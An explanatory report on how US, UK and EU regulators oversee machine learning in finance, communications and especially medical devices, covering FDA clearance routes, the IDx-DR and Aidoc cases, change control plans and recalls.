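# How finance, medical device and communications regulators have handled machine learning

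## What the three kinds of regulator do and what powers they have

Machine learning (ML) systems are software that developers fit to data instead of programming with explicit rules. Lenders use them to score applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and online platforms use them to find illegal posts. Regulators of finance, medical devices and communications have dealt with such systems for years, mostly under laws written for other purposes. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of authorised medical devices that contain artificial intelligence begins in 1995 and now has about 1,450 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

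### How machine learning differs from ordinary software

In rule-based software, a programmer writes down each condition. A lender's program might refuse anyone who has missed three payments in a year. An examiner can read that rule, ask why the limit is three, and predict how the program will treat the next applicant.

The developer of an ML system starts with past cases whose outcomes are known, such as old loans that borrowers did or did not repay. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The developer then runs the model on cases held back from training and counts the errors. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this kind of test suits regulators because the model has one job, so the tester knows what to measure. The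 tester can also define in advance the range of inputs the model will receive, and a second tester with the same data should get the same result.

A good test score covers only cases that resemble the test data. A model trained on one hospital's scans may do worse at another hospital with older machines or younger patients. Accuracy can also fall after release as conditions change, a problem known as drift. For example, a credit model fitted to years of low interest rates is based on little data about borrowers whose payments have just doubled. Developers can retrain the model on fresh data, but the product in use then differs somewhat from the approved one. US device law is poorly suited to such changes because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards.

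Decisions made by an ML model are also harder to explain. When a rule-based program refuses a loan, the lender can name the rule, but an ML model's refusal may depend on the combined effect of thousands or millions of numbers. Analysts can estimate which inputs mattered most, but different methods can give different answers. This is a problem when the law entitles a customer to an explanation, or when a regulator has to show why a firm treated two similar people differently.

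### The steps of regulation

A regulator may supervise only the firms, products and activities within its perimeter, a legal boundary that legislatures draw in different ways. For medical devices, the perimeter depends on intended use, meaning what the maker says or shows a product is for. Software that looks for signs of a stroke in a brain scan is a device, but Congress excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, along with some programs that advise clinicians and let them check the basis of the advice.

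In US finance, which regulator oversees a firm usually depends more on the type of charter the firm holds than on what it does, according to *Who Regulates Whom?* (Labonte, 2023), a guide for members of Congress. Two firms in much the same business can therefore answer to different regulators. Regulators' remits are not always clear in the United Kingdom either. The National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, notes in *Principles of effective regulation* (2021) that regulators with blurred remits have to work closely together.

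A regulator publishes what it expects of the firms it regulates. It may then check a firm or product before letting it into the market, monitor the firm's behaviour afterwards, and take enforcement action when the firm breaks the rules. Few regulators give equal weight to all of these. The NAO's *An Overview of Regulation for the new Parliament 2023-24* (2024) uses online safety in the UK as its worked example, where there is no entry check. Parliament sets out duties in an Act, the communications regulator Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and companies assess their own risks and act on them. Ofcom then monitors compliance, revises its codes based on what it learns, and punishes breaches.

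Regulators need staff for every step of this work. Ofcom needed almost 350 additional staff by 2023-24 for online safety, an increase of more than 35% on its whole workforce in 2019-20. The National Audit Office has repeatedly found that regulators struggle to recruit specialists, both in computing and in other fields. For example, the bodies responsible for workplace safety and food had trouble finding toxicologists.

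Whether a regulator checks products before sale or punishes harm afterwards determines who bears the burden of proof. Under an entry check, the seller must provide evidence that satisfies the regulator before the product can be sold. This causes delay, and evidence about an ML system may also become outdated. Without an entry check, the agency has to notice the problem, gather proof and win its case while the product stays on sale. Labonte describes this pattern with cryptocurrency in the United States, where firms could issue new products until an agency brought an action, and actions took a long time to prepare. Because agencies proceeded case by case, one product could face a penalty while a similar one stayed on sale. An advantage of punishing harm afterwards, for a new technology, is that the regulator need not foresee every way a product could go wrong.

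Bank regulation is more intrusive than US securities regulation, which relies much more on disclosure, on the view that investors may take any risks they know about. Bank examiners collect confidential information inside the bank and can order changes before anyone has lost money. Banks comply because regulators can, as a last resort, withdraw the bank's charter or deposit insurance, or seize the bank.

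### Statutes, rules and guidance

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, usually in general terms. Agencies fill in the details with rules, also called regulations, which firms are legally required to follow. Guidance is an agency's published statement of what it expects or how it interprets the law, and it is not legally binding by itself.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019) governs how the FDA writes and uses guidance. A company may take a different approach from the one in an FDA guidance document if it still satisfies the statute and the rules. But FDA staff may depart from guidance only with a justification and a supervisor's agreement. Guidance documents may not use words such as "must" and "shall", except to describe an existing legal duty.

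In finance, guidance tends to carry more weight than its legal status suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 101 laws, codes and guidelines, of which five concern financial services. None of the five creates a statutory duty, yet the study classes 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable in practice. This is likely because firms need their supervisor's continuing approval to keep their licences, which makes them reluctant to treat its guidance as optional.

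Rules also differ in whether they specify the actions a firm must take or only the result it must achieve. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, requires firms "to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers" but leaves the method open. Rules that specify only a result apply to ML systems without mentioning them, which helps explain how regulators could start work on ML without waiting for new legislation. They also leave firms less sure of what will satisfy the regulator.

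### The regulators

Eleven bodies recur in what follows. The table gives the main legal basis of each and what needs its permission.

| Body | Main legal basis | What needs its permission |
|---|---|---|
| FDA (US) | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Products: most moderate-risk and high-risk devices |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, MHRA (UK) | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Products: makers register devices with it, and separate certifiers assess most of the riskier ones |
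| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, OCC (US) | National banking legislation of the 1860s | Firms: national banks |
| Federal Reserve (US) | Federal Reserve Act of 1913 and later banking acts | Firms: bank holding companies, and state banks that join the system |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, SEC (US) | Securities laws of the 1930s and 1940 | Firms: exchanges, brokers and many investment advisers; it also registers securities for public sale |
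| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, FINRA (US) | Private body under SEC oversight | Firms and people: brokers and their staff |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, CFPB (US) | Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | Neither firms nor products |
| FCA (UK) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Firms: most financial businesses |
| Bank of England, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, PRA (UK) | The same Act | Firms: banks, insurers and major investment firms |
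| Federal Communications Commission, FCC (US) | Communications Act of 1934 | Firms: broadcasters and other users of radio spectrum; products: radio equipment |
| Ofcom (UK) | Communications Act 2003; Online Safety Act 2023 | Firms: broadcasters and many spectrum users; online services need no licence |

Device regulators come closest to licensing an ML system itself. The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) sorts devices into three classes by risk and reviews the riskier ones before sale. Makers of devices in every class must follow general requirements such as reporting adverse events. In the UK, the MHRA designates the private certifiers that do most of the checking before sale. It monitors safety itself and can take a device off the market. It spent £162 million on medicines and devices together in 2022-23.

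Financial regulators mostly license firms, and they encounter ML systems as tools that licensed firms use. Prudential supervisors check that banks and insurers are run safely and can meet their obligations. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the PRA are prudential supervisors, and all three can examine a bank and order it to change its practices. Conduct regulators oversee how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The FCA is mainly a conduct regulator, but it is also the prudential supervisor for the many firms outside the PRA's remit.

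Staff numbers in the NAO's overview give some idea of how closely each regulator can examine the firms it oversees. In 2022-23 the PRA had 1,449 staff for around 1,500 institutions, or about one per institution. The FCA had 4,520 staff for around 42,000 businesses, or about one for every nine. An FCA supervisor cannot know each firm's models as well as a bank examiner might.

In the securities markets, the SEC requires firms to disclose risks and can bring cases for fraud, but it generally cannot stop a firm from taking a risk. FINRA, a private non-profit organisation, handles much of the daily oversight of brokers. It writes rules for them, examines them and disciplines them.

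The CFPB writes consumer protection rules for banks of every size, examines those with more than $10 billion in assets as well as some non-bank lenders, and brings enforcement cases. It does not license firms. Its legal powers to examine firms and bring cases have not changed, but it currently makes little use of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 1 December 2026 in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Since adopting new priorities it has opened one new case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in the past. The bureau said it was reducing the burden on firms and respecting the limits of its statute. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026.

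Communications regulators license the use of scarce radio spectrum, which gives them power over broadcasters and mobile networks. The FCC also writes and enforces rules on telephone calls, whoever makes them. Ofcom's newer responsibilities cover search engines and services on which users post content or interact with one another, a boundary that later proved hard to apply to chatbots. Ofcom can fine such services and demand information from them. ITPro reported in *New Ofcom guidelines show it’s getting tougher on big tech* that in extreme cases Ofcom can also enter a firm's premises and hold executives criminally liable.

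### General-purpose models

Most of the systems these bodies have supervised do one job, but people can use a general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, in many ways its developer did not choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems "that can perform a wide variety of tasks". Large language models are the best-known kind. Many general-purpose models are also generative AI, meaning they produce text, images, sound or code, and nobody can list their possible outputs in advance.

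The model's breadth comes from its training. According to Wang and colleagues, developers hide words in huge amounts of text and train the model to fill them in, so the text itself supplies the right answers. To do this well, the model builds an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks nobody trained it on. Another firm can then adapt it with instructions or a little further training, without knowing how the original developer built it.

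The same breadth makes the test described earlier unworkable. With no single task, there is no obvious thing to measure, and no one can specify the inputs in advance. Evaluators instead use collections of sample questions meant to reveal general abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues think the link between those scores and performance on a real task is often quite weak.

Responsibility is also split between the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product or service. They may be the same company, but often a bank or a software business buys access to a model from a developer that no financial or medical regulator supervises. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes the risk of regulating only one side. Duties on developers alone may give a "free pass" to specialists who adapt a model for dangerous uses, while duties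 on the specialists alone may leave out the companies with the most influence over the technology.

Regulators' existing powers apply to a firm (such as a chartered bank), a product (such as a device with a stated purpose) or a use (such as a telephone call or a decision to refuse credit). A general-purpose model does not fit into any single category, because the same model might draft a bank's letters to customers, answer a patient's question about chest pain and supply the voice in an automated call. A different agency would have some claim to regulate each of these uses.

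Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should concentrate on how models are used. They say rules for the model itself can address only technical properties such as its size, and are therefore "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Bank regulators already regulate the use of cryptocurrency in a similar way. Labonte notes that they can control how banks deal in it even where they have no jurisdiction over cryptocurrency itself. But a bank can decline to hold a risky asset more easily than it can find and repair a fault inside a model that another company built. How far regulators can extend their present powers to such a model, and where they would need new ones, depends a good deal on how well those powers have worked on the simpler systems they already cover.

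## How the FDA decides whether an AI medical device may be sold

### What counts as a device

The FDA first decides whether a product is a medical device. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as any instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body, unless it works mainly by chemical action, as drugs do. Because intended use depends largely on the maker's labels, advertising and other statements, a company can often avoid the definition by limiting its claims. For example, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that studies users' data and offers wellness advice. The company said the feature did not need FDA review before release, according to MedTech Dive.

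Intended use also affects how much a maker has to prove. Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells software that looks for appendicitis and other urgent conditions in CT scans. The FDA (2026) cleared the software in January for triage, meaning that it alerts a specialist to look at a suspicious scan sooner. The specialist still reads every scan in full and makes the diagnosis. If Aidoc marketed the same software for diagnosing appendicitis, the FDA would review it under a different regulation and have more reason to worry about missed cases.

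The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including all the authorised AI products described below. Their makers usually have to meet "special controls", which are requirements the FDA writes for one type of device, such as a particular test or warning. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm if they failed. A new type of device also starts in class III by default, even if it poses little risk.

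### The three routes to market

Most class II devices that need review go through 510(k) clearance. The maker chooses a predicate, a similar device that is already lawfully on sale, and submits a comparison of the two along with labels, software documentation and test results. The reviewer checks that both devices have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the reviewer also checks whether the differences raise new kinds of safety questions and whether the data show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA calls a device that passes "substantially equivalent" to its predicate. The maker does not have to prove that the device improves anyone's health.

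A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to move the device out of class III. The reviewer weighs the device's benefits against its risks directly. When the FDA grants a request, it creates a new category with its own special controls, and later products in that category can use the 510(k) route.

High-risk devices need premarket approval. The maker must show with scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA also examines how the maker manufactures the device, and it may consult a panel of outside experts. Strictly, the term "FDA-approved" applies only to devices that have gone through this route successfully, though news reports often use it more loosely for AI products.

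On all three routes, reviewers mostly assess the maker's evidence. For ML software, they look at whether the test cases were separate from the training data, who decided the correct answers, and whether the results met targets the maker set in advance. They do not normally run the software on their own test cases.

### A full case: IDx-DR

In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that diabetes causes and that can lead to blindness if untreated. Muoio reported in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* that IDx-DR was the first AI system the FDA had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images. A worker at a primary care clinic photographs each eye twice, and the software reports whether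 it has found more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others repeat the test in a year.

*IDx-DR*, a page by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. At 10 primary care sites, the device's maker enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never done so before and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images of each patient with a different camera. Three expert readers graded those images without seeing the software's result, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

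The software and the expert readers both produced usable results for 819 participants. The software correctly flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures beat their targets, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

Sensitivity only narrowly exceeded the target, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true figure could be below the target. The analysis also left out 35 participants who had no completed expert grade. If all of them had been diseased, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software detected every participant whose retinopathy was above a certain severity, so it seems to have missed mainly the milder cases. However, it missed 3 of the 19 people with swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight.

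The FDA concluded that patients could tolerate these errors. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a repeat test gives another chance to catch a missed case. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The special controls for the new category require clinical performance data, user training, several warnings and a protocol for deciding when a software change is large enough to matter. This protocol is an early version of the change control plans described in the next section.

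### How many positive results would be false

The chance that a positive result is correct depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease. Prevalence in the trial was 24.2%, or 198 of 819 people (the FDA's summary gives 23.8%). The company had deliberately raised it by recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar for part of the study.

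A clinic that tests the same patients every year would probably see a lower prevalence, because many patients with the disease would already have gone to a specialist. If the prevalence is 5% and the clinic tests 1,000 people, the software would flag 173/198 of the 50 people with the disease, or about 44, and 65/621 of the 950 people without it, or about 99. The table compares these results with those at the trial's prevalence.

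| Per 1,000 people tested | Prevalence 24.2% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 242 | 50 |
| Correct positive results | 211 | 44 |
| Missed cases | 31 | 6 |
| False positive results | 79 | 99 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 27% | 69% |

With the same accuracy, about a quarter of the software's positive results would therefore be wrong in one clinic and more than two-thirds in the other. Negative results become more reliable as prevalence falls. At 5% prevalence, fewer than 1 in 100 people with a negative result would have the disease, compared with about 4 in 100 in the trial. The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays the same, which may be optimistic if patients in later rounds have earlier and fainter signs of disease.

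The authorisation is also limited to the conditions of the trial. It covers adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it requires one model of camera. The software does not test for glaucoma or other eye diseases. The trial measured agreement with expert readers, so it does not show how many people kept their sight because of the test.

### How predicates can replace a trial

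Once the FDA had authorised IDx-DR, other makers could use it as a predicate, as BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted at the time. The company also used it as the predicate for a modified version. According to Innolitics, it obtained clearance by stating that the changes did not affect clinical performance and referring back to the original trial. This is reasonable for a small change, but the special controls require clinical data from anyone entering the category, so a competitor with different software would need to supply its own. A competing device, AEYE-DS, obtained clearance in the same category in November 2022, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

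In other categories, the FDA accepts tests on old records. The predicate (the existing device used for comparison) for Aidoc's January 2026 clearance was an earlier Aidoc product that flags only aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. The FDA (2025) had cleared that product in May 2025, 24 days after receiving the application. The new product flags eleven conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture, but not aortic dissection. Aidoc argued that the two were equivalent because both alert specialists to urgent findings without changing the order in which other scans are read. The new product sent alerts in an average of 45 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds for the old one, but Aidoc considered the times comparable because either would save several minutes.

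To test accuracy, Aidoc ran the software on 1,769 existing scans from six US sites, with 280 scans for each condition. Three senior radiologists decided the correct answers. Sensitivity ranged from 94% to 99.3% across the eleven conditions, and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%. These results are strong, but a larger share of flags would be false in a hospital, because about half of the test scans for each condition were positive, far more than a hospital would normally see. If 2% of scans showed appendicitis, for example, about half of the appendicitis flags would be false. Checking for eleven conditions at once adds more false alarms. If the errors were independent, about 24% of scans with none of the conditions would receive at least one flag, but the errors probably overlap, which would make the figure lower.

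Aidoc used old scans, so the study could not measure whether alerts led to faster treatment or better recovery. In March 2026 the FDA cleared another version for four more conditions, based on the same kind of study and with the same aortic dissection product as the predicate.

A chain of predicates can also bring a new kind of product into an old category. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app that talks with people with type 2 diabetes and helps them adjust their insulin. Its official category is "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which was originally meant for lung tests. The category has since grown to include drug-dose calculators, and UpDoc's predicate was an insulin calculator called d-Nav. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that UpDoc's public summary reports no clinical testing. The idea did have some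 clinical evidence behind it from an earlier randomised trial at Stanford, which studied voice-based AI for managing insulin prescriptions.

Some in the industry want less review. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) requirements under certain conditions, and it denied the petition in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's reasons, including variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The FDA also rejected the argument that earlier clearances of similar devices made further review unnecessary. It seems willing to ask for less evidence when a device has a predicate, but still wants to review each new product.

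### What the public record contains

The FDA updated its list of AI devices on 4 September 2026, according to its device news log, *CDRH New* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in that version. Radiology accounts for 76% of them, probably because hospitals hold large collections of digital images suitable for training models. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) describes 510(k) clearance as the most common route. Of the 86 AI devices the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 84 took the 510(k) route, two took the De Novo route and none went through premarket approval, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

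The list is a rough guide. The FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications (AuntMinnie, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*), so it can miss a device whose maker described it in other words. It can also be out of date. Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, found that the agency had not updated it between September 2024 and July 2025.

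Public summaries differ in how much they disclose about the people in the tests. The IDx-DR summary gives participants' age, sex, race, ethnicity and type of diabetes, and it reports whether accuracy varied with most of these. Aidoc's summary gives age, sex, the make of scanner and the thickness of the image slices, but not race or ethnicity. It reports only overall accuracy for each condition, so a hospital cannot see whether the software works equally well for men and women or on every make of scanner. Makers write 510(k) summaries themselves, and these are not always checked closely. Aidoc's summary, for example, ends by describing both products as tools for finding blood clots in the lungs, though neither product is designed to do that.

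In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management Considerations and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. It recommends that makers of AI device software describe their training and test data and report performance for different groups of patients. The FDA later put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish if resources permit. The agency's news log lists no final version from June to late September 2026, so the guidance was apparently still a draft at that point.

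### The European route

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies do most of the review before sale. National authorities approve and audit them, and a device maker chooses one and pays for its work. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that needs this review. The notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical documents, including its evaluation of the clinical evidence. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU.

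In Europe, makers do not have to find a predicate. They can use clinical data from an equivalent device, but they must show close technical, biological and clinical similarity and have adequate access to the other device's data. This makes it harder to rely on a competitor's trial than under the 510(k) route. The European regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, which leaves out most diagnostic software. As a result, an outsider can usually learn more about how a maker tested an AI product from its FDA summary than from its European certificate.

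### Foundation models and generative AI

Reports conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses a foundation model or generative AI. A device can use a foundation model without being generative, for example if it only answers yes or no.

The FDA has authorised devices built on foundation models. In its January 2026 summary, Aidoc describes its software as "foundation model-based" and says it fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a narrower purpose), then locked it so that it does not change during use. The predicate from May 2025 was also derived from a foundation model. Aidoc's software flags a fixed list of conditions and shows preview images from the scan, but it writes no text, so reviewers can still judge it by its answers on a set of scans, as they would any other single-purpose system.

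It is less clear whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised such a device. But in June UpDoc's maker had announced that its FDA-cleared platform uses large language models to talk with patients. HLTH (2026) links this announcement to the December 2025 clearance, although Innolitics was unsure whether the two concerned the same version of the product. The FDA's decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but does not identify a language model.

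One possible explanation is that UpDoc uses a language model only for conversation, and that the FDA does not consider this enough to make it a generative AI device. The app calculates insulin doses with fixed rules, within limits set by the patient's clinician. A language model used this way could still cause harm by misinterpreting a patient's blood sugar reading and passing the wrong number to the calculator. On the public evidence, the FDA has authorised foundation models and has probably cleared one product with a generative component, though it does not describe the product that way.

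*Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes a more ambitious product in development, Cognita's software that assesses chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report. The breakthrough designation gives Cognita closer contact with FDA reviewers and priority review, but does not allow it to sell the product. In July 2025 the FDA said it would look for ways to mark devices on its list that contain foundation models, including large language models, so that doctors and patients could recognise them.

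## Device updates, recalls and enforcement after sale

### Why updates strain one-time review

The FDA reviews one version of a device. If the maker later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, the maker generally has to submit a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval. This is rarely a problem for the maker of an infusion pump, but the developer of an ML model may want to retrain it often. Retraining can change every number in the model, and reading the code shows little about the effect, so the developer has to test the whole model again. A version that is more accurate on average may still do worse for some patients.

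Most makers lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale. Locking prevents a bad update from making a model worse, but it also stops the model from adapting when a hospital buys new scanners.

Many makers do apply again. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) grouped the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list by product name and found 1,195 distinct devices, so roughly a quarter of the entries seem to be further authorisations of products already on the list. Each one takes reviewers' time, and yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

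### What a change control plan contains

An optional predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker get permission in advance for later changes to a device. The maker submits the plan with the device application, and the FDA reviews the two together. The maker can then make the listed changes without applying again. In a webinar on the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA staff described three parts of a plan.

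The first part describes the changes and how well the changed device must perform. The FDA advises makers to list only a few specific changes that they can test. Makers must also state whether updates will be automatic and whether every customer will receive the same version. A model that retrained itself separately at each hospital would gradually become a different product at each one.

A test protocol then sets out how the maker will collect new data, decide the correct answers, retrain the model and measure the result against targets fixed in advance. The maker has to keep the test cases away from the developers, who could otherwise try 20 retrained versions on the same cases and release the one that happened to score best. The protocol also covers how the maker will release the update, tell users about it and watch for problems.

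In the impact assessment, the maker compares the changed device with the original and weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. The maker also considers the changes together, because changes that are harmless separately can cause problems in combination. For example, one update might make the software more sensitive and another might let it accept images from an older, noisier scanner. Together, they could cause far more false alarms than either would alone.

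The FDA accepts plans for retraining on new data of the same kind, for supporting other makes of scanner, and for adapting a device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. A plan cannot change the device's intended use. The maker needs a new application for any change that the plan does not list or that fails the plan's tests, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Changing the plan usually requires a new application too.

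If a competitor uses a device with a predetermined change control plan as its predicate, it must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise, a chain of 510(k) clearances could depend on software that no reviewer had seen.

### Retraining inside and outside a plan

The FDA's webinar gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. If the maker retrains the model and it processes images 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, the maker can release the new version after documenting the change in its own quality records. A version for use with a different dose of the drug would need a new application, because the plan does not mention dosing.

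A retrained model can also fail the plan's performance requirements. Suppose the plan requires 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity on a test set of 200 images with lesions and 200 without. One retrained version finds 184 of the lesions (92%) and correctly clears 174 of the images without lesions (87%), so the maker can release it. A second version correctly clears 186 images (93%) but finds only 176 lesions (88%). It gives more correct answers overall, 362 against 358, but the maker cannot release it under the plan because its sensitivity is below 90%.

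These invented targets are simpler than those in a real plan. With only 200 lesions, the 95% confidence interval for the first version's sensitivity is about 87% to 95%, so a reviewer might ask for a larger test set.

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has updated its product under an authorised plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, no patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the maker had to check that the model performed no worse than before in any subgroup.

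### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA required a protocol for software changes when it authorised IDx-DR in 2018, before it proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, which helps staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart, and accepted a plan for later changes to the software.

Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers all devices, with or without AI. The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023, the final version on 4 December 2024 (FDA, 2024) and the current version in August 2025 (FDA, 2025).

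The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider defined and documented them at the first one. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of these changes must be, and that its concept of a "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU device law.

Few American makers use predetermined change control plans so far, though estimates differ. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. IntuitionLabs, citing Innolitics, puts the share for 2025 at 10.2%. The last two figures together imply about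 60 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the researchers must have identified plans in different ways. About one in ten seems a reasonable estimate for recent authorisations.

Dabek and colleagues could not explain why so few makers use plans. One likely reason is that a maker has to predict future changes and design tests for them before it has sold anything, which is worthwhile only if it expects to update often. Hospitals also learn less about the plans than they could. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 72% of the plans had public records covering the changes, the test protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates.

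### How recalls and adverse event reports work

Under US device law, a recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it, so a maker can recall software by sending customers a patch. Makers start almost all recalls themselves. The FDA then classifies each recall by how serious the harm could be and monitors it until the maker has dealt with the affected products. The FDA can also order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death, but it rarely does.

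Makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can choose to report. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. In Europe, makers issue field safety notices when they correct a device, and national regulators post them online.

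Both systems depend on someone noticing a fault and connecting it with the device, which is easier with a broken pump than with a wrong prediction. If software misses a tumour, the scan looks like any other negative scan. If a doctor finds the tumour a year later, they may assume it grew in the meantime. A single miss is not necessarily a malfunction either, because the FDA authorised the device knowing it would make some errors.

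A gradual decline is even harder to detect. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% at a hospital that tests 100 people with the disease each year. The expected number of missed cases rises from 10 to 15 a year. But chance alone would produce 15 or more misses in about one year out of 14 if sensitivity stayed at 90%. The hospital would need several years of data, or data from other hospitals, to be confident that the model had got worse. It would also need to know every patient's true diagnosis. According to *AEGIS*, MAUDE cannot capture this kind of decline because such a decline is not a reportable event.

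Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, provide some evidence of how much adverse event reports miss. They searched MAUDE and the field safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices, and found no matching report or notice for 826. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 of those 826. The search relied on the names of devices and makers, so it may have missed reports filed under other product names.

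### Two studies of recalled AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%), counting a recall once for each of these devices it covered. Makers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards, which have little to do with an algorithm.

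About 43% of the recall events (79) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of this difference probably arose because many AI devices had only recently received clearance, so there had been little time for late recalls. The rate for all 510(k) devices comes from a study of devices authorised between 2008 and 2017.

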